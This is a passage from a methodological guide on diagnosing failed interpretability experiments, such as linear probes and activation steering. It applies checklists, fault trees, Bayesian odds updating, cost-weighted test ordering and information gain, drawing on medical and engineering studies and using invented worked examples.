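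Adebayo and colleagues were using explanations to find faults in a model. Here the explanation itself has failed, so the list needs entries that their classification lacks, including the objective and the metric. It also needs an entry for the reader, who may notice a clue and still make the wrong decision. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for sale, given its predictions and the highlighted images. When the classifier relied on backgrounds, most participants noticed that the highlighting was in an unexpected place, but some still recommended the product. The median rating was 2 or 3 out of 5, depending on the explanation method.

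Adebayo and colleagues add that their categories may not suit bugs caused by a combination of factors. A plain list of causes has the same weakness.

### What a missing cause costs

A list directs attention to its own entries, which helps if the true cause is among them and does harm if it isn't. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber et al., 2021) measured both effects in an experiment with 90 medical students in Berlin. Each student diagnosed six simulated patients with shortness of breath and could order up to 30 tests per patient.

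One group of students gave a diagnosis. A second group first had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. The remaining students got the same instruction and a checklist of 17 possible diagnoses, which contained the right answer for three of the six patients. They knew the right answer might not be on the list.

| Condition | Correct diagnoses | Mean confidence (10–100) | Time per case |
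|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 0.49 | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Instruction to write a list | 0.53 | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| Checklist with the right diagnosis | 0.75 | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| Checklist without it | 0.43 | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

The checklist helped a great deal when it contained the answer. The drop from 0.49 to 0.43 when it didn't could easily be chance. After adjusting for the difficulty of the cases, the estimated effect was a loss of 3 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 15 to a gain of 9. The rise in confidence was clearer. After the same adjustment, students with an incomplete checklist were about 10 points more confident than students with no checklist, but no more accurate.

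The students' own lists explain part of this result. Even with a checklist of 17 diagnoses, they wrote down only about four per patient. Their lists included the right diagnosis in 89% of cases when it was on the checklist, 66% when it wasn't, and 69% when they had no checklist. A student who leaves a diagnosis off the list is unlikely to arrive at it later. Listing it isn't enough either, since students with the complete checklist listed the right diagnosis in 89% of cases but chose it in 75%.

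The participants were students, and the cases were typical examples of common conditions. An experienced researcher with an unusual failure may respond differently to a list. But that researcher's list is more likely to be incomplete, because nobody has compiled a standard list of causes for failed interpretability experiments, as medicine has for breathlessness.

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice what a list leaves out. They showed students a diagram of reasons a car might not start. The full version had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Some students saw a version with three of the six branches missing. All the students estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch they saw, and they were warned that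 the named branches probably didn't cover everything.

Someone who noticed the omissions would have added the missing share to "other". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the figures, including those for a repeat of the study with professional car mechanics.

| Participants | Missing branches | Share given to "other" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 0.078 | |
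| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 0.140 | 0.468 |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 0.227 | 0.611 |
| 13 mechanics | None | 0.060 | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 0.215 | 0.441 |

The two groups of students moved only 16% and 28% of the missing share to "other" and spread the rest over the branches they could see. The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, moved 41%. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, but the mechanics still overlooked more than half of what was missing in a field they knew well. In a second study, people who saw a diagram with missing branches also thought the car was less likely to fail to start. For the same reason, a researcher with a short list of possible faults may trust the experiment too much.

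*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) later tested three explanations for this effect. The main cause was availability, the tendency to judge something as likely when examples of it come to mind easily. "All other problems" brings few examples to mind. Ambiguity about which branch a cause belonged to added to the effect. Participants' trust that the diagram was complete accounted for none of it.

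Doctors show a similar bias. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave physicians short descriptions of patients and asked for the probabilities of various diagnoses and outcomes. The physicians tended to discount possibilities that the question didn't name. This fits support theory, the idea that people judge an event as more probable when its description lists specific ways it could happen.

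Splitting a cause into several branches can make it seem more likely and distort the ranking. Slovic and colleagues report that people attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of problems when the diagram showed them as two branches instead of one. A researcher who divides "data" into wrong labels, shortcuts and unrepresentative examples, but leaves "localization" whole, may overestimate the probability that the data caused the failure simply because of the split. One way to check is to also estimate the probability of the combined branch and see whether the estimates for its parts add up to it.

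People may neglect missing causes because those causes don't come to mind. Thinking of more causes before estimating any probabilities might therefore help, but the evidence is mixed. When Kämmer and colleagues told students to write down alternatives, accuracy rose by only 4 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the instruction may have been too vague.

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) found that people who had to produce more reasons for a fault gave a lower share to "all other problems" than people who had to produce fewer. They seem to have taken the difficulty of the longer task as a sign that few other causes existed. This affected mainly people who knew little about the subject. Those who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled, and they corrected better for missing branches, though still not fully.

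It makes sense for an interpretability team to start from a ready-made list, such as the nine entries above, and add causes specific to the experiment. A colleague who hasn't seen the list can then write a second one. The more causes that appear on only one of the two lists, the more both may have missed. The team can estimate the probability of "other" from its record of how often a past failure had a cause nobody had listed, which is a better guide than how hard it was to think of more entries.

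### The parts of a fault tree

A fault tree shows whether each possible cause could produce the failure alone, which a list does not. The method comes from American aerospace and missile programmes of the early 1960s. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a NASA manual, recounts its history. Early in the Apollo project, someone calculated the probability of sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them back. The result was so low that NASA avoided numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry took up such methods after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the American nuclear regulator published the first *Fault Tree Handbook* in 1981.

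The root of a fault tree is the top event, the failure that needs explaining, which engineers draw at the top of the page. In an example from *An introduction to fault tree analysis*, the top event is the failure of a fire protection system to respond to a fire, and one of the events below it is the failure of the water system to activate. The analyst asks what could have caused each event until the branches end in basic events, which the analysis doesn't break down further.

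Gates connect the levels. An OR gate means any one of the events below it is enough to cause the event above, and an AND gate means all of them have to happen. If a fire system has two pumps and needs only one, pump failure cuts off the water only when both pumps fail, so those two failures go under an AND gate.

A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any event makes it insufficient. The minimal cut sets therefore list every way the failure can happen that the tree covers. Preventing the top event requires preventing at least one event in each minimal cut set.

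In training slides, Ericson (1999) recommends starting a fault tree early in the design, when changes are still cheap, and using it again during operation to find the root cause of problems. A researcher who draws the tree while planning an experiment may be able to eliminate a possible cause of failure before running it.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher adds a sentiment direction to the activations at one layer of a model, and the model's continuations don't change. The causes and probabilities in this example are invented. The steering has no effect if the direction is wrong (A), if the layer is wrong (B), or if both later layers undo the change (C) and the researcher steers only one layer (D). Later layers counteract steering in some real models.

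```
Steering has no effect
└── OR
    ├── A: the direction is wrong
    ├── B: the layer is wrong
    └── AND
        ├── C: later layers undo the change
        └── D: the researcher steers only one layer
```

Writing $F$ for the failure, the tree is equivalent to

$$F = A \lor B \lor (C \land D)$$

The minimal cut sets are {A}, {B} and {C, D}. The set {A, C} would also cause the failure, but it isn't minimal, because A alone is enough.

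Neither C nor D is a problem alone. Steering a single layer is normal practice, and a model that undoes changes at one layer may still respond to changes at several. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that several common, nearly harmless events can combine to cause a serious accident, and that these combinations are often more dangerous than a single rare mishap. In an interpretability experiment, an AND gate often joins a fact about the model to a choice by the researcher, who can change only the choice.

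Suppose that before the experiment the researcher puts the probability of A at 0.2, of B at 0.15 and of C at 0.5. D is certain, since the researcher did steer only one layer. If A, B and C are independent, the experiment works only when all three are absent:

$$P(F) = 1 - (1-0.2)(1-0.15)(1-0.5) = 1 - 0.34 = 0.66$$

This experiment was more likely to fail than to succeed. If the researcher steers several layers, and this stops later layers from undoing the change, D no longer holds and the last branch disappears:

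$$P(F) = 1 - (1-0.2)(1-0.15) = 0.32$$

Changing one setting cuts the probability of failure by about half, even though the direction and the layer are as doubtful as before.

Engineers often approximate the probability of the top event by adding the probabilities of the minimal cut sets. Here that gives 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.85, far above the correct 0.66, because the sum counts cases with several faults more than once. The approximation is accurate when all the probabilities are small. If each of the three were a tenth as large, the sum would be 0.085 and the correct value 0.083. *Can We Trust PSA?* reports that, for industrial risk models, the standard method based on minimal cut sets gives wrong results in a significant proportion of cases. Experiments fail much more often than nuclear reactors, so the exact formula is a better choice for them.

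Now suppose the steering has failed, and the researcher wants to know why. Because A always leads to failure, Bayes' theorem reduces to a simple division:

$$P(A \mid F) = \frac{P(A)}{P(F)} = \frac{0.2}{0.66} \approx 0.30$$

The same calculation gives 0.23 for B and 0.76 for C. The three probabilities add up to 1.29, which is possible because faults can coexist. In this example, about 27% of the failures involve at least two of the three faults.

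A list of rival diagnoses doesn't show this. If the researcher assumes that exactly one of the three is to blame and scales the original probabilities to add up to 1, they become 0.24 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.59 for C. The order stays the same, but the assumption leads to errors once test results arrive. Suppose a test shows that later layers do undo the change. On a list of rivals, A and B would drop to zero and the researcher would stop looking for other causes. In the tree, the probability of A falls from 0.30 to 0.20, its value before the experiment. Because C and D already explain the failure, it is no longer evidence that the direction is wrong, but it isn't evidence that the direction is right either.

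Stopping at the first fault is a recognized error in medicine. *Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration* calls it "search satisficing" and gives the example of a clinician who finds a serious head injury and doesn't look for a neck injury. The first diagnosis is right but incomplete, whereas in premature closure it may be wrong.

The tree also helps the researcher interpret a repair that doesn't work. Suppose the researcher steers several layers, and the continuations still don't change. If this repair overcomes C, the direction or the layer must be wrong, with probabilities of 0.63 for A and 0.47 for B. Later layers may still have been undoing the change in the original experiment. The probability of C is still 0.5, because a wrong direction or layer would have made the new experiment fail whether or not C was true. If the researcher goes back to steering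 one layer and then corrects the direction and the layer, the experiment will fail again half the time, so it is safer to leave each repair in place while testing the next.

These calculations assume that the faults are independent, and often they aren't. Slovic and colleagues describe the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. The systems' electrical cables ran close together, and one fire damaged all five systems. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Under an AND gate, a common cause can make the top event far more likely than the product of the separate probabilities.

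When two basic events under an OR gate share a source, the top event is less likely than if they were independent, but harder to repair. The steering researcher, for example, may have used the same small set of reviews to find the direction and to choose the layer, so unrepresentative reviews could spoil both. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the direction is wrong whenever the layer is wrong, with the same individual probabilities as before. The probability that the original experiment fails drops from 0.66 to 0.60, but correcting the layer alone would never rescue a failed experiment, since the direction would still be wrong. The tree should therefore show a shared source as a separate event.

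### A tree for the working list

The nine entries of the working list fit into a tree too. For the imaginary sentiment probe, it might look like this:

```
The probe scores well below its baseline
└── OR
    ├── The activations it reads don't contain the information
    │   └── OR
    │       ├── The model doesn't represent sentiment anywhere
    │       ├── AND
    │       │   ├── The information is at another layer or token
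    │       │   └── The researcher read only one place
    │       └── Other
    ├── They contain it, but the probe doesn't extract it
    │   └── OR
    │       ├── The training labels are wrong, or a shortcut misled the probe
    │       ├── AND
    │       │   ├── The model stores the information in a nonlinear form
    │       │   └── The probe is linear
    │       ├── A bug affects the training of the probe
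    │       └── Other
    └── The probe extracts it, but the comparison doesn't show it
        └── OR
            ├── The test labels are wrong
            ├── The baseline had more information than the probe
            ├── A bug affects the scoring
            └── Other
```

The three main branches cover every case: the activations don't contain the information, they contain it but the probe doesn't extract it, or they contain it and the probe does extract it. Splitting a failure by yes-or-no questions partly protects against the bias that Fischhoff and his colleagues found, because an unknown cause must fall under one of the branches. Each branch then has its own "other" category, which is narrower than a single "other" for the whole tree. It is easier to think of further reasons why a probe might not extract information that is there than to think of "other reasons why the experiment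 failed".

Some entries on the working list belong in more than one place in the tree. Wrong labels can spoil either the probe's training or the measurement of its score, and so can bugs. If a single event could do both, such as a faulty script that labelled all the reviews, it should have the same name in both branches, and the probability calculation should count it once. Other entries can be left out. The tree has no branch for a mismatched objective, because the probe was trained directly on sentiment, and none for reader error, because the probe's score needs little interpretation. A tree for a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle would need both branches, and they might be the largest. An unsound method, in this experiment, would be a linear probe used on information that isn't linear.

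A branch is deep enough when each event at the end of it has its own test or repair. For example, "the training labels are wrong" can stay as one event if the researcher can only relabel the whole set. If two annotators produced the labels and one of them is available to redo the work, the event is worth splitting by annotator.

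## Rank the causes and choose the order of tests

To choose the order in which to test the causes in a list or tree, the researcher needs a rough probability for each cause, an estimate of how long each test will take, and a rule for revising the probabilities after each result. Testing the most probable cause first can waste days if that test is slow and a slightly less probable cause can be tested in an hour.

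### Bayes' rule in odds form

The probability of a cause before a test is its prior, and the probability afterwards is its posterior. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that the cause is at work divided by the probability that it isn't. A prior of 0.25 is odds of 0.25/0.75, or 1 to 3. Bayes' rule then takes one multiplication:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{cause})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{no cause})}$$

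The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the result is if the cause holds as if it doesn't, so a ratio of 1 leaves the probability of the cause unchanged.

Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer that is positive for 72% of men who have the cancer and 7% of men who don't. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 10.3. For an 80-year-old man with a prior probability of 80%, a positive result raises the odds of cancer from 4 to about 41, or a probability of 98%. For a 25-year-old with a prior of 0.5%, the same result leaves the probability below 5%.

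People often ignore the prior. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 553 American primary care practitioners. One question described a disease that affects one person in 1,000, and a test that detects every case but is also positive for 5% of healthy people. It asked how likely a person with a positive result was to have the disease. The median answer was 95%, but the correct answer is 2%. A researcher makes the same mistake by treating a result significant at the 5% level as 95% likely to be true.

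### Probability divided by cost

In 1995 Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse described decision-theoretic troubleshooting, a method for repairing faulty devices. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 2013) restates the method's central rule, which is to divide the probability of each fault by the cost of checking for it and check the fault with the highest ratio first.

The proof compares two neighbouring tests in a sequence. Let $R$ be the probability that the fault is still unfound when the researcher reaches them. Testing cause 1 and then cause 2 has an expected cost of $c_1R + c_2(R - p_1)$, because the second test is necessary only if the first finds nothing. The reverse order costs $c_2R + c_1(R - p_2)$. The first order is cheaper when

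$$\frac{p_1}{c_1} > \frac{p_2}{c_2}$$

Any sequence that breaks this rule somewhere gets cheaper if the researcher swaps the two offending tests, so the cheapest sequence follows it throughout.

The proof assumes that exactly one fault is present, that every test is conclusive, and that the effort a test takes doesn't depend on what came before it. The effort of repairs doesn't affect the order, because the researcher will have to make the same repair no matter when they find the fault. The exception is a cause that they can test only by repairing it. For example, if the only way to find out whether bad labels are to blame is to write new ones, all the work of relabelling counts as part of the test.

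*A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (Kalagnanam and Henrion, 2013) compared the rule with the habits of experienced motorcycle mechanics. Two mechanics gave the order in which they would check the possible causes of five common symptoms. They also estimated how probable each cause was and how many minutes it took to check. (This paper first appeared in 1988 and Breese and Heckerman's in 1996, earlier than their citation dates.)

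For an engine that idled badly, one mechanic checked for a clogged jet second and an air leak third. By his own estimates, the leak was five times as probable and took half as long to check. His order would take a calculated 50 minutes on average, while ordering the checks by probability divided by checking time would take 32. Across all the symptoms and both mechanics, ordering the checks this way would save 14% of the time. Nobody timed actual repairs. The mechanics may also have had aims other than speed. Kalagnanam and Henrion suggest that their habits might have evolved to bring in as much money as a customer would tolerate.

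When shown the new sequences, one mechanic accepted that they were better. The other rejected them because he preferred to follow the causal path through the engine. Interpretability researchers may similarly prefer to work through an experiment from the data to the metric.

### A worked ranking

The following example is invented, including every number in it. A researcher trains a probe on one layer of a small language model to detect sarcasm in reviews, and it reaches an AUROC of 0.56. The failure has survived the checks for noise and power, and the researcher draws up this table:

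| Cause | Test | Probability | Hours | Probability per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Relabel a sample by hand and retrain | 0.30 | 6 | 0.050 |
| Localization | Train a probe at every layer | 0.25 | 2 | 0.125 |
| Scale | Repeat on a larger model of the same family | 0.20 | 20 | 0.010 |
| Objective | Train the probe to rank pairs of reviews, which is what AUROC scores | 0.10 | 4 | 0.025 |
| Implementation | Plant an artificial signal in the activations and check that the probe finds it | 0.10 | 1 | 0.100 |
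| Other | None | 0.05 | | |

Suppose first that the researcher goes by probability alone, and takes the cheaper test first where two causes are equally probable. The order is data, localization, scale, implementation, objective. Each test costs its hours multiplied by the probability that the researcher gets as far as running it:

$$6 + 0.70 \times 2 + 0.45 \times 20 + 0.25 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 4 = 17.25 \text{ hours}$$

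By probability over cost, the order is localization, implementation, data, objective, scale:

$$2 + 0.75 \times 1 + 0.65 \times 6 + 0.35 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 20 = 13.05 \text{ hours}$$

Most of the time saved comes from running the larger model in 25% of cases instead of 45%. The reverse order is the slowest possible and takes 28.40 hours.

In 5% of cases the researcher spends all 33 hours and finds nothing. Breese and Heckerman allow for this with a "service call", in which someone else repairs whatever is wrong for a fixed charge. The closest equivalent in a research group is to have a colleague rebuild the experiment from the written plan.

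There is a good reason to depart slightly from the cheapest order. The layer sweep uses the same code as the original experiment. If a bug scrambles the activations, the probe will fail at every layer, and the researcher will wrongly cross localization off the list. Running the implementation control first gives

$$1 + 0.90 \times 2 + 0.65 \times 6 + 0.35 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 20 = 13.10 \text{ hours}$$

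Checking for bugs before running the sweep takes an extra three minutes on average, but it lets the researcher interpret the results of all the later tests. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) shows that for independent medical tests, the order changes the expected cost but not the value of the information. That result doesn't apply here because the tests aren't independent, since a bug can spoil the sweep without being revealed by it.

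### Update after a layer sweep

Real tests are seldom conclusive. A sweep over the layers may miss the right place because the information is at a token the researcher left out, or it may find a good score by chance. Suppose the control has passed, and the sweep is negative with probability 0.2 if localization is at fault and 0.95 if it isn't. To keep the arithmetic simple, we use the original priors, since the control changed them only slightly.

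The prior odds of localization are 1 to 3, and a negative sweep has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.95, or 0.21. The posterior odds are 0.07, so the probability of localization falls from 0.25 to 0.066. The probabilities of the other causes increase in proportion to their priors, with data rising from 0.30 to 0.37 and scale from 0.20 to 0.25.

At 0.066, localization would still rank above the objective because the sweep takes only two hours. But repeating the same sweep would be a poor use of that time. Likelihood ratios multiply only if the tests' errors are independent, and a second sweep over the same tokens would miss whatever the first one missed. A sweep over different tokens is a new test with its own likelihood ratio.

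A positive sweep has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.05, or 16, and raises localization to 0.84. This depends heavily on the 0.05, which has to be the false-alarm rate of the whole sweep. If the researcher allows a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of 12 layers, and the layers err independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} = 0.46$$

Even if such a sweep never missed a real effect, its likelihood ratio would be only about 2.2, and a positive result would raise the probability of localization to only 0.42. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the actual false-alarm rate would be lower than 0.46, but still well above 0.05.

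Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found it in research that measures how similar two networks are by comparing all their layers and reporting the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so they can look more alike even when unrelated. The expected inflation is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$ for $M$ comparisons. If it grows as fast as that bound allows, searching 360 combinations of layer and token would inflate the best score about 1.5 times as much as searching 12.

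Their remedy is to include the search in the null distribution. For a probe, the researcher shuffles the labels, refits the probe at every layer, and keeps only the best score. After a few hundred shuffles, the 95th percentile of these scores gives a threshold that the best score from a full sweep will exceed by chance only 5% of the time.

The threshold can be surprisingly high. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, searched the 1,024 attention heads of the language model Mistral-7B for heads that arrange demographic groups the way the groups' survey answers do. Attention heads are the units that move information between tokens. With shuffled labels, the 95th percentile of the best head's correlation was 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the demographic attributes.

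The real heads beat this threshold for all six pairs of attributes, but their scores were still inflated. When Robbani chose the best head on part of the material and scored it on the rest, the correlation for race combined with religion dropped from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32. A researcher whose sweep gives a positive result should likewise expect a lower score on new examples.

*One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026), a study of probes on protein data, shuffles the labels the same way at every layer, which preserves the dependence between layers. It also shuffles labels only within each protein, because shuffling between proteins would change the task and lower the threshold. For reviews, the equivalent might be to shuffle within each website, if some sites have far more sarcasm than others. The study then tests each shuffled run against a threshold built from the remaining runs. The fraction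 that pass directly estimates the false-alarm rate, which you need to calculate the likelihood ratio.

Refitting a linear probe on shuffled labels takes little time if the probe is fitted by least squares. *Excess Separability* (2026) estimates that 1,000 shuffles over 24 layers take seconds on a laptop, because the slow part of the fit doesn't depend on the labels and can be reused. This shortcut doesn't work for logistic probes. The same paper avoids correcting for the number of layers by naming one statistic in advance.

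Correcting for layer selection sometimes changes the scores very little. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reselected layers within each training split and found that selection had inflated its scores by at most 0.010. That much inflation wouldn't matter for a probe that scored 0.90 at the new layer, but it could for one that rose from 0.56 to 0.58.

The chance of missing a real effect also needs an estimate. One way is to plant a weak signal at a random layer, run the sweep, and repeat this many times. If the sweep misses the signal in a fifth of the runs, 0.2 is a reasonable estimate, provided the planted signal is about as strong as the real effect you expect.

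### Where the priors come from

Engineers can often look up how frequently a component fails. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) takes its priors from the manufacturer or from observation. Interpretability has no tables of failure rates, so researchers have to rely on experience, which varies with where they work.

Kalagnanam and Henrion's mechanics disagreed so much about the probabilities that they ranked the causes in different orders, probably because dealerships mostly service new motorcycles and independent garages see older ones. Similarly, a researcher who works with carefully checked datasets and new code should expect different faults from one who collects labels on the internet and uses an established library.

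Expert estimates can also be consistently too high. Morgan and colleagues asked practitioners to estimate the probability of pneumonia in a patient with signs of it. The median estimate was 80%, while the published evidence supports 25% to 42%. After a negative X-ray, the median estimate fell to 50%, while the evidence supports 10% to 19%. The practitioners' median likelihood ratio for a negative X-ray was about right, so the error came from the prior. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports similar overestimates among 414 family physicians in Istanbul.

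A researcher who judges each cause separately may overestimate the probability of every one. If exactly one fault is present, the probabilities must add up to 1, so listing them together and adding them up shows any excess. Dividing each by the total makes them add up to 1 and preserves their ratios, so the order of the tests doesn't change.

A record of past failures is better than memory for estimating how likely each cause is. With only a few cases, the researcher can add one imaginary case to each cause so that none gets a probability of zero. If 5 of a group's last 12 failures came from the data and the list has six causes, the estimate for data is $(5+1)/(12+6)$, or 0.33. A cause that the group has never seen gets 1/18, or 0.06.

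The record should include only failures that passed the initial checks. The faults that Bai and colleagues found in most projects don't justify a high prior on implementation errors. Rerunning the code would have exposed many of them, and a project can contain a fault unrelated to its disappointing result.

The order of tests often stays the same even when the priors are wrong. In the sarcasm example, the prior for scale would have to rise from 0.20 to above 0.50 before its 20-hour test moved ahead of the test for the objective, assuming the objective's prior stayed at 0.10. The order of the first two tests is more sensitive to the priors, since implementation moves ahead of localization if its prior is above 0.125, but switching them adds only three minutes.

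Larger errors in the estimated probabilities also add little time. If the true probabilities are 0.10 for data and 0.40 for scale, but the researcher still uses the order from the table, the diagnosis takes 17.85 hours on average, 0.6 hours more than with the best order. Kalagnanam and Henrion found that their rule kept its advantage over the mechanics' sequences until the estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Running a test would usually be a better use of an hour than refining the priors.

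### Expected information gain

Probability over cost works for tests that each concern a single cause. Some tests instead divide the causes into groups, and de Kleer and Williams offer a way to compare them. They measure the remaining uncertainty by its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

which is zero when one cause is certain and highest when all are equally probable. For each test, the researcher works out the entropy after every possible result, averages these values by the probability of the results, and subtracts the average from the current entropy. The difference is the expected information gain, in bits.

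Their simplest example is a chain of four inverters, electronic components that turn a 1 into a 0 and vice versa. The input is correct and the output is wrong. If all four are equally likely to be faulty, it is best to measure in the middle, because either result rules out half the chain. If the first inverter is two and a half times as likely to fail as each of the others, it is better to measure directly after it.

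The code for an interpretability experiment is a similar chain of steps that loads the text, extracts activations, trains the probe and calculates the score. Comparing the saved activations with those from an independent program can show whether the fault is in the first two steps.

de Kleer and Williams assume that all measurements cost the same. On that assumption, the first test in the sarcasm example would be data, which gains 0.88 bits if the test is conclusive, ahead of 0.81 for localization and 0.47 for implementation. Dividing by hours changes the result:

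| Test, if conclusive | Bits gained | Bits per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Localization | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Data | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Objective | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Scale | 0.72 | 0.04 |

Implementation now comes first, with localization close behind. Unlike the ratio of probability to time, information gain accounts for a test's errors. With the error rates assumed above, the layer sweep gains only 0.40 bits, or 0.20 per hour, which is a second reason to run the control before it. The method considers only one test at a time, so it doesn't always find the fastest sequence. Here it gives the order that takes 13.10 hours.

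### When a test isn't worth running

A test isn't worth running if its result can't change the researcher's next step, even if the result would be informative. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* applies this principle to medicine, where a test is useful only if its result is likely to affect how the doctor manages the patient.

*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) expresses the principle as two probabilities. A doctor should test only when the probability of disease falls between them. Below the lower one, the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing.

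Böttcher and Felder give formulas for both. Let $b$ be the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, $l$ the loss from treating someone who doesn't, and $c$ the cost of the test. The test detects a fraction $Se$ of the sick and correctly clears a fraction $Sp$ of the healthy. Then

$$p_{\text{low}} = \frac{(1-Sp)\,l + c}{(1-Sp)\,l + Se\,b}, \qquad p_{\text{high}} = \frac{Sp\,l - c}{Sp\,l + (1-Se)\,b}$$

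When an experiment fails, the treatment is a repair. Suppose that relabelling the whole sarcasm dataset would waste 40 hours if the labels were fine and save a net 60 hours if they had caused the failure. The six-hour test on a sample is right 90% of the time in either case. The test is then the best choice when the prior probability that the labels caused the failure is between 0.17 and 0.71. At a prior of 0.30, the researcher should run the test. At 0.80 it would be better to relabel without testing, and at 0.10 to leave the labels alone.

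The range narrows as the test takes longer. If the test took 20 hours, the lower threshold would be 0.41 and the upper one 0.38, so it wouldn't be worth running at any probability. The researcher would then relabel if the probability was above $l/(l+b)$, here 0.40, and otherwise move on to another cause.

### The costliest cause to miss

How sure a doctor must be before treating a patient depends on what happens without treatment. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, clinicians may treat a patient for malaria even when that diagnosis isn't very probable, because malaria can kill quickly and the alternatives are less urgent. They want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

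Some faults in an experiment also do damage for as long as nobody finds them. If three other projects use the same code to extract activations, a bug in it spoils four experiments, while a badly chosen layer spoils one. The researcher can give each cause a weight $w_i$ for the harm it does per hour while undiscovered. The argument about swapping neighbouring tests then leads to a slightly different rule, which is to start with the highest value of

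$$\frac{w_i\,p_i}{c_i}$$

With a weight of 4, implementation scores 0.40 and ranks well above localization at 0.125. Any weight above 1.25 would put it first.

A wrong diagnosis can also give a team false reassurance. A team that wants the probe as a monitor for dangerous behaviour might conclude from its failure that the model doesn't represent the behaviour, when the probe was reading the wrong layer. The researcher should therefore test localization and the data thoroughly before accepting that the model lacks the representation, even if that explanation has the highest prior. De Kleer and Williams suggest ending a diagnosis when one candidate reaches a probability of about 0.9, and using a higher threshold when a wrong diagnosis would do more harm.

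### One change at a time, or several

If a researcher relabels the reviews and moves the probe to another layer in the same run, and the AUROC rises to 0.80, they can't tell which change helped. Changing one factor at a time avoids this problem and is the better default when runs take little compute and the aim is to explain the failure.

Changing several things at once can be faster when each run has a long fixed delay, such as a day's wait for computing time. In the sarcasm example, the researcher could correct the labels, the layer and the objective together. These causes have a combined probability of 0.65. If the probe still fails and the corrections were sound, all three can be ruled out, and the probability that scale is the cause rises from 0.20 to 0.57. If the probe succeeds, the researcher can undo the changes one by one to find which one mattered.

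Changing several things at once can also mislead, because one correction may hide the benefit of another. For example, relabelling by hand might leave only 200 reviews, too few to train a good probe even at the right layer. It is safer to keep the training set the same size, or to retrain the probe with the original labels on the same 200 reviews for comparison.

Breese and Heckerman describe a more systematic version, in which the troubleshooter changes a device's configuration to isolate part of it. For example, someone who can't print on a network printer can try a local one. The result shows whether the computer or the network is more likely at fault, before anyone inspects individual components. An interpretability researcher can similarly run the new code on the model, data and layer from a published experiment that worked. If the code reproduces the published result, a general bug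 is unlikely; otherwise, the problem is probably in the code or the settings.

If the working experiment and the failed one differ in eight ways and exactly one difference causes the failure, testing the differences one at a time takes about 4.4 runs on average. Switching half of the remaining candidates in each run always takes three.

Halving doesn't work if the failure needs two of the differences together, or if either of two faults is enough to cause it. With two suspects, such as labels and layer, it is better to run all four combinations: both original, new labels only, new layer only, and both new. The last combination is needed because if both are faulty, fixing only one might not improve the result, as in the steering example.

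## Test the data

Data can undermine an experiment in four ways, and each needs a different fix. Some labels may be wrong. The classes may differ in some other feature, called a confound, which lets a method separate them without detecting the property of interest. The researcher may have trained the method on one kind of text and used it on another. If the experiment uses a model built for testing, that model may be unlike the models it is meant to represent.

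### Relabel a sample

To estimate how many labels are wrong, the researcher asks two people to relabel about 100 randomly chosen examples without seeing the existing labels. Reading the probe's most confident mistakes is a faster way to find mislabeled examples, but it overstates how common they are.

The error rate limits how much wrong test labels can explain. If the classes are balanced and a random fraction $\eta$ of the test labels are flipped, the observed AUROC is related to the true one by

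$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{obs}} - 0.5 = (1 - 2\eta)(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

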